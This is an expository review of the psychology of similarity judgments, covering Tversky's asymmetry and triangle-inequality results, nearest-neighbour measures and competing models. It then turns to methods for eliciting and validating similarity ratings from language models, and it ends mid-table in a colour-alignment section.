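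A second experiment, with new pairs and several other kinds of comparison, also found no asymmetry in ratings. The asymmetry appeared only when Aguilar and Medin had the same people rate both directions. Someone who has rated North Korea's similarity to China and is then asked about China's similarity to North Korea may suppose that the answers should differ. The direction of a comparison probably matters to people, but its effect on ratings is small and depends on how the experimenter asks.

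Asking about difference instead of similarity can also change the results. Researchers who subtract a similarity rating from 1 to get a distance assume that difference is the opposite of similarity. This is usually close to true. Tversky found a correlation of −.98 between similarity and difference ratings over 21 country pairs. But when he asked one group which of two pairs was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies. The students knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. Tversky concluded that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

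### Changing the other options

Tversky also argued that the similarity of two items depends on what else is under consideration. In one experiment he asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. The options always included Sweden and Hungary. The third was Poland for one group of 35 students and Norway for another.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
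|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

A fixed distance from Austria to each country can't explain why Sweden was chosen more often than Hungary in one row and much less often in the other. Tversky argued that features gain weight when they help sort the items into groups, and he called this their diagnostic value. When the list included Poland, students tended to group Poland with Hungary and Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they tended to group Norway with Sweden and Austria with Hungary. Across twenty such pairs of lists, changing the third country moved choices in the predicted direction by nine percentage points on average.

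A simpler explanation for the Austrian example is that Norway took votes from Sweden, because anyone who thought Austria resembled Scandinavia now had two countries to choose from. Sweden and Norway together got 40% in the second group, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the first. With groups of 35, that difference could easily be chance.

Vote-splitting explains less of Tversky's experiment with drawings of faces. The target had a neutral expression, and the options were a frowning face, a smiling face and a third that either smiled or frowned. When the third face smiled, 44% of people chose the frowning face as most similar to the target, but when it frowned, only 20% chose either of the two frowning faces. Even so, the general effect is doubtful. Researchers who later repeated this kind of study and ruled out vote-splitting found no sign of a remaining effect in their pooled data.

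Ratings avoid vote-splitting because nobody has to choose between the items. Tversky had groups of 30 to 36 students rate pairs of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, for similarity. The average rating was higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. The difference (t = 2.11 with 15 degrees of freedom) falls just short of the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test, so it is suggestive at best.

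### Why a broken triangle proves little

Suppose people's answers put Jamaica and Cuba 0.2 apart, Cuba and Russia 0.2 apart, and Jamaica and Russia 0.9 apart. The detour through Cuba is 0.4, less than half the direct route. Squaring and double-centring these distances, as in classical scaling, gives this table:

| | Jamaica | Cuba | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.184 | 0.036 | −0.221 |
| Cuba | 0.036 | −0.072 | 0.036 |
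| Russia | −0.221 | 0.036 | 0.184 |

Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1) by the table scales it by 0.405, and multiplying (1, −2, 1) by the table scales it by −0.108. The remaining eigenvalue is zero. As with the awkward colours, the negative eigenvalue rules out an exact map.

But adding 0.5 to every distance gives 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4, which fit on a straight line with Cuba in the middle. The negative eigenvalue rises to zero. With any larger constant, the three countries form an ordinary triangle. Adding a large enough constant removes violations of the triangle inequality from any table of distances, because the indirect route gains the constant twice and the direct route only once. A violation may therefore mean only that the scale has the wrong zero point, so Tversky didn't claim that his example refuted the inequality.

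Tversky and Gati strengthened the test in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (1982) by adding a second requirement, segmental additivity. If b lies on a straight line between a and c, the distances from a to b and from b to c must add up to the distance from a to c.

An example is a set of house plants that differ in pot and leaf length (the numbers are again invented). Short and medium leaves are 0.15 apart, medium and long leaves 0.15, and short and long leaves 0.3, so leaf length is additive. Plants that differ only in pot are 0.3 apart. If a short-leaved plant and a long-leaved plant in different pots are 0.9 apart, the triangle inequality fails, because 0.3 + 0.3 is less than 0.9. Repairing it requires adding a constant of at least 0.3 to every distance. But adding 0.3 puts neighbouring leaf lengths 0.45 apart and the extremes 0.6 apart, so leaf length is no longer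 additive. A larger constant has the same problem, so no constant satisfies both the triangle inequality and additivity.

Tversky and Gati ran tests of this kind with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. They found that items differing in two separate respects tended to be further apart than the triangle inequality and additivity together allow. This counts against holding both assumptions, but someone could still keep the triangle inequality by giving up additivity. Doing so would rule out most of the usual maps, because distances along a straight line in them add up.

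Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, took another route. If similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as Shepard proposed, then adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

s(a,c) ≥ s(a,b) × s(b,c)

In an online study, 431 people rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 9, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Random ratings would violate the triangle inequality 25% of the time. The share of people who violated it was significantly higher than that for 4 of 19 sets of three countries and 10 of 21 sets of other items. It was 41% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 59% for razor, knife and fork. In a second analysis, which left out ratings too low to allow a violation, the result for countries was no longer clearly above chance.

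The conversion also treats a rating of 9 as a distance of zero. If people give razor and knife a 9 because they are very similar but not identical, the true distance is above zero, and a constant again has to be added to the converted distances.

### Counting nearest neighbours

In 1986, Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson avoided the problem by looking only at which item is each item's nearest neighbour. Adding a constant to the distances, or stretching them in any way that preserves their order, doesn't change which item is nearest.

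The dimension of a space limits how many points can share a nearest neighbour. If b and c both have a as their nearest neighbour, they are at least as far from each other as either is from a. The side bc is therefore the longest in the triangle, or tied for longest, so the angle at a is at least 60°. *Maximizing the Maximum Degree* (2024) recounts that Eppstein, Paterson and Yao used this observation to bound the number of such points. In the plane, at most six directions around a point can be at least 60° apart, and reaching six requires tied distances, so without ties at most five points can share a nearest neighbour. With ties, the limit is the maximum number of equal balls that can touch a central one, which *kissing number of sphere packing* gives as 2 in one dimension, 6 in two, 12 in three and 24 in four.

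Tversky and Hutchinson summarised a whole table with two numbers. Let Nᵢ be the number of items whose nearest neighbour is i. For n items, centrality is the average of the squares:

C = (1/n) Σ Nᵢ²

Every item has one nearest neighbour, so the average of Nᵢ itself is always 1. Squaring makes C large when a few items are the nearest neighbours of many others. Reciprocity measures whether being nearest is mutual. Let Rᵢ be the rank of item i among the neighbours of its own nearest neighbour. If a's nearest neighbour is b, but a is only b's fourth nearest, then the rank for a is 4. Reciprocity is the average rank:

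R = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

Despite the name, a higher value means that nearness is *less* mutual. The lowest possible value is 1.

Here are invented similarities for the word "fruit" and six kinds of fruit.

| | apple | orange | banana | grape | plum | lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| apple | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| orange | | | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
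| banana | | | | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| grape | | | | | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| plum | | | | | | 0.49 |

All six kinds have "fruit" as their nearest neighbour, and the nearest neighbour of "fruit" is "apple". Centrality is therefore (6² + 1²)/7, or 5.29, the highest value possible for seven items. The six kinds rank first to sixth among the neighbours of "fruit", and "fruit" ranks first among those of "apple", so reciprocity is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 1)/7, or 3.14. No flat map can represent this table correctly, because six points on a flat map cannot share a nearest neighbour without ties. Removing "fruit" lowers both centrality and reciprocity to 1.33, and the nearest neighbours then no longer rule out a flat map.

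A map with more dimensions could fit "fruit", because the number of points that can surround another grows quickly with the number of dimensions. High centrality is therefore evidence against a map with few dimensions, but not against every possible space. Tversky and Hutchinson also used a stricter standard. If the items are like points drawn at random from a smooth distribution, centrality should not go much above 2, even in many dimensions. Of the 100 sets of similarity data they examined, most of the perceptual ones met this standard, but many of the conceptual ones didn't, especially when the items included a category name. *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, by Tversky, Rinott and Newman, explores centrality as a routine check on multidimensional scaling.

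Researchers can also test symmetry using only the rank order of the judgments. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) describes an index of how far a set of judgments meets the conditions that symmetry requires, without assuming that the numbers on a scale are evenly spaced.

### Repairing the map

Defenders of spatial models mostly answered Tversky by adding something to the distance. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that dissimilarity also depends on how crowded the space is around each item:

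D(a,b) = d(a,b) + uρ(a) + vρ(b)

where d is the ordinary distance, ρ is the density of other items nearby, and u and v are weights. If u is greater than v, and China has more close neighbours in people's minds than North Korea has, China will seem more different from North Korea than the other way round. To explain broken triangles, Krumhansl suggested that people sometimes compare two items only on the dimensions they have in common, such as communism for Russia and Cuba. Yearsley and colleagues object that her model doesn't specify when people do this or which dimensions they pick.

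Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetries can come from properties of single items even when the similarity between them is symmetric. His model multiplies a symmetric similarity by a bias towards one of the items, much as the similarity-choice model does for mistakes. *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence* (Johannesson, 1997) makes a related proposal, in which the similarity of a to b is their symmetric similarity multiplied by the prominence of b and divided by the prominence of a. If the symmetric similarity is 0.50 and China is 1.2 times as prominent as North Korea, then North Korea's similarity to China is 0.60 and China's similarity to North Korea is 0.42.

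These models have more in common with Tversky's than it may seem. If the weights of separate features simply add up, then f(A−B) equals f(A) − f(A∩B), and the asymmetry in the contrast model becomes

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)]

The asymmetry depends only on the overall salience of each item. A symmetric similarity plus a fixed adjustment for each country would produce the same ratings, so asymmetry alone can't show that people use features rather than positions.

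A better way to tell the spatial and contrast models apart is to give two items the same additional attribute. In a spatial model, the distance between the items stays the same because they don't differ on the new dimension. In the contrast model, the attribute adds a shared feature and makes them more similar. Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, found that it increased similarity in a study of 244 students judging forms and figures. A spatial model can still fit many such results by changing how much attention each dimension gets, but Yearsley and colleagues complain that nobody has an independent way of predicting these changes.

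In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths brought the spatial and feature-based accounts of similarity closer together. They extended Shepard's argument about generalization from unbroken regions of a space to any set of items, including all those that share a feature. They weighted each set by its probability. The chance that a fact about one item extends to another is the total weight of the sets that contain both, divided by the total weight of the sets that contain the first. If the invented features from earlier are weighted equally, a new fact about North Korea would extend to China with probability 6/8, or 0.75, but one about China would extend to North Korea with probability 6/14, or 0.43. The calculation has the same form as another of Tversky's models, in which similarity is a ratio of feature weights. On this view, a map and a list of features both describe which groups of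 items people think are likely.

The asymmetry may also come from how people compare items rather than how they store them. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* took a large language model's vectors for countries, which are points in an ordinary metric space, and compared them using a function modelled on features. The results included asymmetries and violations of the triangle inequality, and they correlated with human judgments. So judgments that violate the metric axioms don't rule out a stored representation that obeys them.

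### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more radical objection in 1972. Any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar is uninformative until someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of these groupings is more correct than the others.

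Feature lists have this problem as much as maps do, because someone has to decide which features count. Tversky accepted that people draw up a short list of relevant features for each task before comparing anything, but the contrast model takes the list as given. *On the similarity of features* criticises the model for this, arguing that people pick out features by noticing similarities, so features can't be the independent starting point of an explanation. To say that a cherry and a fire engine share the feature "red", someone must already have judged their colours to be alike.

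Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner answered Goodman in 1993. They agreed that similarity always involves respects, but argued that the comparison itself systematically helps to fix them. In one of their experiments, which Aguilar and Medin describe, people compared A with B and then judged how closely the properties they had found in common belonged to each. They associated these properties more with B, or more with A if they had compared B with A. People seem to take properties from the second item and look for them in the first. If so, "how similar are these?" has a definite enough meaning for psychologists to study, even when nobody names a respect.

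Medin and his colleagues found that what matters about an item can change with the item it is compared to. This makes it harder to represent similarity as a map, because a map gives each item one position for all its comparisons. Hahn et al. (2003) add that both points in a space and sets of features are too simple to describe most natural objects. For example, a list of a face's parts doesn't show whether the eyes are above the mouth.

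## Collecting and checking ratings from a language model

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues had six language models compare every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Their prompt begins "How similar are the two numbers", gives a scale from "0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar)", and adds "Respond only with the rating." The two numbers follow on separate lines. The last line is just "Rating:", so the obvious continuation is a number.

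Suppose a model rates the similarity of 100 and 200 as 0.8 when 100 comes first and 0.7 when 200 comes first. The researcher averages the two ratings and enters 0.75 in two cells of the similarity matrix, where row 100 meets column 200 and where row 200 meets column 100. Doing the same for all the other pairs completes the matrix.

The team chose this range because each number in it is a single token in all six models. With longer numbers, some differences in the ratings might come from how a model splits the digits.

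### Wording, examples and order

Small changes to a prompt can change what the model compares. In many programming languages, str(911) means the characters 9, 1 and 1, while int(911) means the quantity. The original prompt didn't specify which of these to compare, and the team repeated the experiment with each number written in one of these two ways. They measured how well the ratings followed edit distance, the number of digits one has to add, delete or replace to turn one number into the other (1 for 100 and 200). Edit distance alone accounted for about 21% of the variation in the original ratings, averaged over the six models. This rose to 31% with str() and fell to 16% with int().

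Details of the prompt that ought to be irrelevant can also affect the ratings. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate how related pairs of things are in meaning, using 67 everyday things such as a cow and a phone. In some runs, the prompt addressed the model by an invented name, such as "Ms. Olson". The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's was .456 with the names and .521 without them. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, whose correlation was .740 with the names and .758 without them.

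Researchers can also include example ratings in the prompt. Marjieh and colleagues included three in their study of colours, sounds and tastes, mainly to make sure the models replied with a number. But examples also reveal some of the data that the model is supposed to predict. The team limited this problem by using the same three pairs every time, so the prompts revealed only 3 of the 91 colour pairs. Three examples revealed a larger share of the taste data, one in fifteen, because ten flavours make only 45 pairs.

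Examples also show the model how people use the scale. The taste examples had ratings of 0, 0.015 and 0.25, while the musical pitch examples had ratings of 0.20, 0.46 and 0.74. Learning which kinds of pair get low ratings could improve a model's correlation with people's ratings. The published version of the study includes controls for the choice of examples. The number study avoided this problem because it gave the model no examples.

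Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers cancels out any general tendency to treat the first item differently from the second. It also removes the asymmetries that interested Tversky. In the invented example, the two answers differ by 0.1, but the finished table shows only their average. Anyone who wants to test for asymmetry, as *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) does with pairs of countries, has to keep both answers.

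### The number of pairs

The number of pairs to rate grows roughly with the square of the number of items. For *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), ten people each rated all 435 pairs of thirty tools and reptiles. Sixty items would have made 1,770 pairs, about four times as many. The people whose ratings Ogg and colleagues used needed three sessions to rate 2,211 pairs of words, and only eight of them finished.

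Language models don't tire as human raters do, but each question costs money. A thousand numbers make 499,500 different pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders, and about each number paired with itself, takes a million questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet this cost about $160, or 0.016 cents a question. Ten answers to every question would have cost about $1,600, and the team wanted to try several wordings on six models, so they ran the main experiments once, at a temperature of zero.

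Asking a model to rate how similar a number is to itself is a useful check. If it rates the similarity of 347 and 347 well below 1, it may have misread the prompt, and the researcher should investigate before interpreting the rest of the table.

### Similarity from written descriptions

Before prompting became common, researchers often used language models to predict human similarity ratings without asking the models anything. In 2022, Marjieh and colleagues did this for six sets of 120 photographs. They had 328 people describe the photographs, which gave about fifteen descriptions of each. They then ran the descriptions through BERT, an early language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers. The similarity of two photographs was the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

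cos(z₁, z₂) = z₁·z₂ / (|z₁| |z₂|)

This is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

This method needs far fewer human answers, because people describe each photograph separately instead of comparing pairs. *Words Are All You Need?*, a follow-up by Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), estimates that 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs. Even at ten descriptions per image, people would have to write only 500,000 descriptions.

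The plain cosines accounted for an average of just 23% of the variation in human ratings across the six sets. The team then used some of the human ratings to learn a weight for each of the 768 numbers in BERT's embeddings. With these weights, the embeddings accounted for 46% of the variation for photographs not used to learn them. Adding word vectors for the photographs' labels raised this to 66%, compared with 49% for a network that processed the images. Much of this success therefore depended on human similarity ratings as well as on the descriptions.

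The follow-up study extended the method to speech recordings and video clips. It compared descriptions with 611 networks that work directly on images, sound or video. Descriptions generally predicted human ratings better than these networks, and a combination of the two predicted them best.

These studies show how much of people's sense of similarity can be recovered from the way they describe things. They don't show how a model would answer a question, and they can't reveal an asymmetry, because a cosine is the same in both directions. Embeddings are still a useful baseline for prompted ratings. In the experiment by Ogg and colleagues, cosines between GloVe word vectors, which are much simpler than a modern language model, had a rank correlation of .643 with people's ratings. For pairs from the same category, such as two animals, GloVe reached .801 and GPT-4o reached .781. A system can therefore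 correlate highly with people without being able to understand the question.

### Reading the answer

If a model rates colours only in tenths, it has eleven possible answers for 91 pairs, so there will be many ties. Ties are a particular problem for non-metric scaling, which uses only the order of the ratings. Models probably favour round numbers for the same reason that GPT-4 counted letters better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. Ogg and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, but the better models still rated most pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone, near zero. GPT-4o agreed with people less on these pairs (.598) than on pairs within a category (.781), so people seem to make distinctions among unrelated things that the model's ratings miss.

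One way to break ties is to use the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Multiplying each answer by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected rating. Here are invented probabilities for two pairs:

| | P(0.7) | P(0.8) | P(0.9) | Most likely answer | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Pair B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

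At a temperature of zero, both pairs get 0.8, but pair B has the higher expected rating. Averaging ten sampled answers at a temperature of 1 would usually rate pair B higher too, but not always. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer more strongly, so averaging at 0.7 is somewhere between using a temperature of zero and averaging at 1.

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) describes a version of this for GPT-3.5, with a scale from 0 to 20. Each rating was the sum of the five most probable answers, each multiplied by its probability. Whole numbers are convenient because a model can often write one as a single token, whereas 0.83 usually takes several. The description doesn't mention dividing the sum by the total probability of the five answers. Without this step, if the five answers account for only 90% of the probability, the rating is 10% lower than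 their weighted average, so pairs the model is unsure about would seem less similar than they should.

Older evidence favours using probabilities, but it bears on this choice only indirectly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on their knowledge of English. To find out whether a model knows that a plural subject needs a plural verb, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word, or one can ask the model which word is more likely to come next. The direct probabilities generally did as well as the answers to questions, or better. The two measures also agreed less when the question was less like ordinary word prediction.

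But Hu and Levy also used token probabilities to score the answers to their questions. They compared asking a model a question with measuring the probabilities it gives to ordinary text, not two ways of reading the same answer. An expected similarity rating is still an answer to a question, and it isn't obvious what the direct alternative would be, since no ordinary sentence has a probability that equals the similarity of red and orange. Their result and the 2026 study of emphasis by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are both good reasons not to conclude that a model lacks some structure just because its answers don't show it, but neither shows that expected ratings are more accurate than written ones.

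Researchers outside the company that built a model often can't get its token probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models. With a closed model, the only option may be to estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly.

If a model reasons in writing before it answers and the reasoning ends with "so about 0.8", nearly all the probability will fall on 0.8, even if other ratings were just as likely before the reasoning began. To get a meaningful expected rating, a researcher would have to average over many runs, each with its own reasoning. The number study didn't include models of this kind, but Marjieh and colleagues suggest that reasoning could fundamentally change how models produce similarity judgments.

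An intermediate step can bring a model's ratings closer to human judgments. Ogg and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate photographs directly, then had it describe each photograph and rate the descriptions instead. The correlation between its ratings and distances derived from human choices rose from .537 to .665. This is not quite the same as thinking before answering, because the descriptions replaced the photographs.

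### How close could a model get?

GPT-4's similarity ratings of spoken consonants, such as the sounds of "b" and "sh", correlated with people's at .57. How good that is depends on how much people agree with each other. A common measure of this agreement is split-half reliability, the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the raters.

In the 2023 preprint of the sensory study, split-half reliability was .46 for consonants and .90 for musical pitch. In the published version by Marjieh and colleagues it was .63 and .95. A standard adjustment, the Spearman–Brown correction, would produce exactly these changes. Half the raters give a noisier average than all of them, so the raw correlation r understates the reliability of the full average. The corrected value is

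2r / (1 + r)

For consonants this is 0.92/1.46, or .63.

The corrected figure estimates how well the averages from a second, equally large group of people would match those from the first. GPT-4 did nearly as well as such a group, with .57 against .63 for consonants and .92 against .95 for pitch. Marjieh and colleagues therefore describe it as on par with human performance.

This figure, which people often treat as the highest score a model could reach, is only a rough guide to that limit because the second group's averages would contain noise too. If each group's averages are the true values plus independent noise, a model that gave exactly the true values would have a correlation with either group equal to the square root of the reliability. That square root is .79 for consonants and .97 for pitch. GPT-4, at .57 for consonants, therefore has a lot more room for improvement than it would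 if the reliability were the limit.

Comparing a model with individual people can also be misleading. GPT-4o's best correlation with the average of the eight raters in the word experiment was .758. The correlations between pairs of those raters ranged from .363 to .654, so GPT-4o may seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. But an average of eight people is much less noisy than one person's ratings. The general form of the Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of an average of k people from the typical correlation r between two of them:

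kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 8 and the median correlation of .504, this gives about .89. The calculation treats all the differences between people as noise, which they probably aren't, but it suggests that GPT-4o was still some way below the limit.

In the more recent paper *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, GPT-4's correlations with people typically ranged from .60 to .90. But for sarcasm and Gen Z slang, models still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, even in the second of the paper's two studies, where the models did better.

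A model's consistency is weak evidence that its ratings are right. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers will be nearly identical whatever their quality. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's colour correlation is narrow, .84 to .85, because it covers only the chance variation in the model's answers. It doesn't include how much the correlation would change with a different prompt, different examples or a different group of people. Repeating the experiment with a reworded prompt is a more demanding check.

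Missing answers also need attention, because if a model refuses to rate particular items, dropping those answers leaves part of the map based on fewer ratings than the rest. In the word experiment, fewer than 1% of the GPT models' replies were unusable, but the failures were not random. OpenAI's content filter blocked some questions containing "pineapple", "woman" or "cow" when the simulated participant's surname was Kim, Nguyen or Jeanbaptiste. Some smaller models had trouble with "gun" or "woman". Mistral almost always explained its answer, whatever the instructions, so the researchers had to extract the number from the explanation.

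### Repeated answers and real people

Researchers are interested in using models in place of human raters because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, tested this with models that accept images. However, a model can replace the average human rating more easily than it can replace a group of raters. If GPT-4 is asked ten times how similar red and orange are, the spread of its answers shows how uncertain that model is under that prompt. Ratings from different people also vary for other reasons, such as differences in their ideas of what the items are like.

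Ogg and colleagues tried to simulate a group by combining eight surnames with three titles, "Ms.", "Mr." and "Dr.". Each of the 24 simulated participants rated all 4,489 ordered pairs of the 67 words. The team measured agreement within each group with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gives identical ratings. It was .49 for the eight people. Simulated participants agreed much more than that with GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 came closer to the human level, at .58 to .71, but its average ratings matched people's less well. No model had both a realistic amount of variation and a close match to the human average. The simulated participants also didn't closely resemble particular people, and the best match between one run and one person was .633.

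Raising the temperature made the simulated participants differ more from one another, but barely affected how well their average ratings matched people's. For GPT-4, the correlation between the two went from .687 at a temperature of 0.01 to .699 at 1.5.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) found that more varied answers from a model aren't necessarily more like people's. The researchers compared five pairs of related open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had gone through alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers that people, or another AI system, prefer. To simulate different people, the researchers either raised the temperature or began the prompt with a description of someone's race, gender, home town, age and job. For comparison, they also tried unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, both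 intact and with the words shuffled.

In one task, each simulated person chose a colour for a word such as "jealousy" twice. Let w be the difference between one person's two choices and b the average difference between choices by different people. The measure of diversity is the average over people of

|w − b| / √2

If one person picks nearly the same green both times and another picks nearly the same red, w is small and b is large, so the measure is high. It averaged 15.82 for people, and none of the models reached that. Aligned models generally scored lower than their non-aligned counterparts.

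In the other task, respondents chose, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each item. For real people, this probability averaged .43 for animals and .69 for American politicians. Most models scored well below that, though a few without alignment training reached the human level. Alignment training lowered the probability by about .08 on average. Unlike people, the models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals.

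Yet two simulated people agreed with each other no more often than two real people did. The simulated people's answers varied a lot but didn't form groups with different concepts. Across the two tasks, unrelated or shuffled sentences increased diversity more than descriptions of people did, which also suggests that much of the variation was noise. Murthy and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently. The GPT-4 models in the word experiment were probably much larger, and they gave nearly the same ratings for 24 simulated people.

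## Ratings of colours, tones, tastes and other sensory stimuli

GPT-4's colour ratings come from an experiment in which Marjieh and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six kinds of sensory stimulus. The table shows the model whose ratings agreed best with people's in each domain.

| Domain | Items | Description in the prompt | Human data | Best model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
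| Pitch | 25 tones | frequency in hertz | new, 55 people | GPT-4 | .92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | level in decibels | published 1978 | GPT-3.5 | .89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | hex code | published 1954 | GPT-4 | .84 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | phonetic symbol | new, 64 people | GPT-4 | .57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | name | published 1999 | GPT-3.5 | .54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | name | five earlier studies | GPT-3.5 | .42 |

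The 2023 preprint gave .89 for colours, but the published version gives .84. GPT-4 came first or second in five of the six domains.

The models did much better in the first three domains, where the prompt described each stimulus with numbers, than in the last three, where it used symbols or words. Noisy human data explain part of the gap, at least for consonants, where split-half reliability was only .63. Numbers also make the task easier, because a model can compare two stimuli by arithmetic without knowing how they look or sound.

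### What the labels give away

The eight tones in the loudness data ran from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and their similarities came from how often people mistook one for another. People presumably confuse two tones more often when their levels are closer, so subtracting their decibel values would put most pairs in roughly the right order. The correlation of .89 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned anything about loudness.

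The names of the stimuli can also reveal how similar they are. The flavours included sugar, salt-sugar and acid-sugar, whose names show what they have in common. The phonetic alphabet classifies consonants by where in the vocal tract a speaker makes them, and GPT-4's map grouped the consonants in much the same way. When the team asked GPT-4 to explain its consonant ratings, 78% of the explanations contained "articulation" and 51% contained "fricative". These explanations may not describe how the model arrived at its ratings, but the information in a phonetics textbook would be enough to produce such a map.

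A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each from 0 to 255, so it already places the colour in a three-dimensional space. The plain distance between two codes is

√[(R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²]

For the three example pairs in the colour prompt, this distance puts the pairs in the same order as people did:

| Pair | Distance between codes | Human similarity |
|---|---|---|
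| #FF5700 and #FF9B00 (two oranges) | 68 | 0.76 |
| #B3FF00 and #00FF61 (two greens) | 204 | 0.45 |
| #FF0000 and #00B2FF (red and sky blue) | 402 | 0.02 |

Distances between colour codes can also produce a colour wheel. If pure red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta are arranged in a ring in that order, neighbours are 255 apart, colours two steps apart are 361 apart, and opposites are 442 apart. Magenta and red are neighbours because their codes differ only in the amount of blue. The distances between the corners of a regular hexagon have the same order, so non-metric scaling can place the six colours in a perfect ring with zero stress. The ring in GPT-4's ratings is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything from the way people write about colour.

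Marjieh and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of calculation by replacing the hex codes with names such as "electric ultramarine" and "guppie green". The correlation with people's judgments was still .79. However, the names came from a website that converts codes into names, and a model trained on such pages might be able to turn the names back into codes. In another test, 17 people in Britain described the colours with tags, and GPT-4 rated the similarity of the lists of tags. The correlation fell to .53, but a model can do little arithmetic with a list of tags, so this result is better evidence that ordinary words carry information about colour similarity.

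### Matching colours without labels

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) compared the models directly with formulas for colour distance. The study used 93 colours (4,278 pairs) and ratings from 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes on the same 0-to-7 scale, without example ratings, and the team averaged five answers for each pair.

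GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of .77 with those of people with ordinary colour vision, and GPT-3.5's had one of .62. The plain distance between colour codes, which can be calculated by hand, reached .60. A formula based on LAB coordinates, which colour scientists designed to make distances match perceived differences, reached .71. By this measure, GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than the plain distance, and GPT-4 did only a little better than the LAB formula.

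A correlation relies on the researcher to say which colour in one table corresponds to which in the other. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and had a program work out the correspondence from the dissimilarities alone, using a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. The program looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours i and j for people, D′ₖₗ is the dissimilarity of colours k and l for the model, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the program matches colour i with colour k. A term counts only if the program matches i with k and j with l, so a good matching pairs up colours whose dissimilarities to all the others are about the same.

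Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of red and orange as 0.2, orange and green as 0.6, and red and green as 0.9. The model's table has three unlabelled colours, x, y and z, with values of 0.3 for x and y, 0.5 for y and z, and 0.8 for x and z. If x is red, y is orange and z is green, the two values for each pair differ by 0.1, and the squared differences add up to 0.03. Swapping red and orange raises the total to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16, or 0.21. The other four matchings are also worse than the first, so the program can identify all three colours without their labels.

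With 93 colours, the program can't try every matching and may return a poor one, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the matching with the lowest mismatch. They looked at the labels only after choosing this matching, to count how many colours the program had matched correctly.

| Compared with people | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
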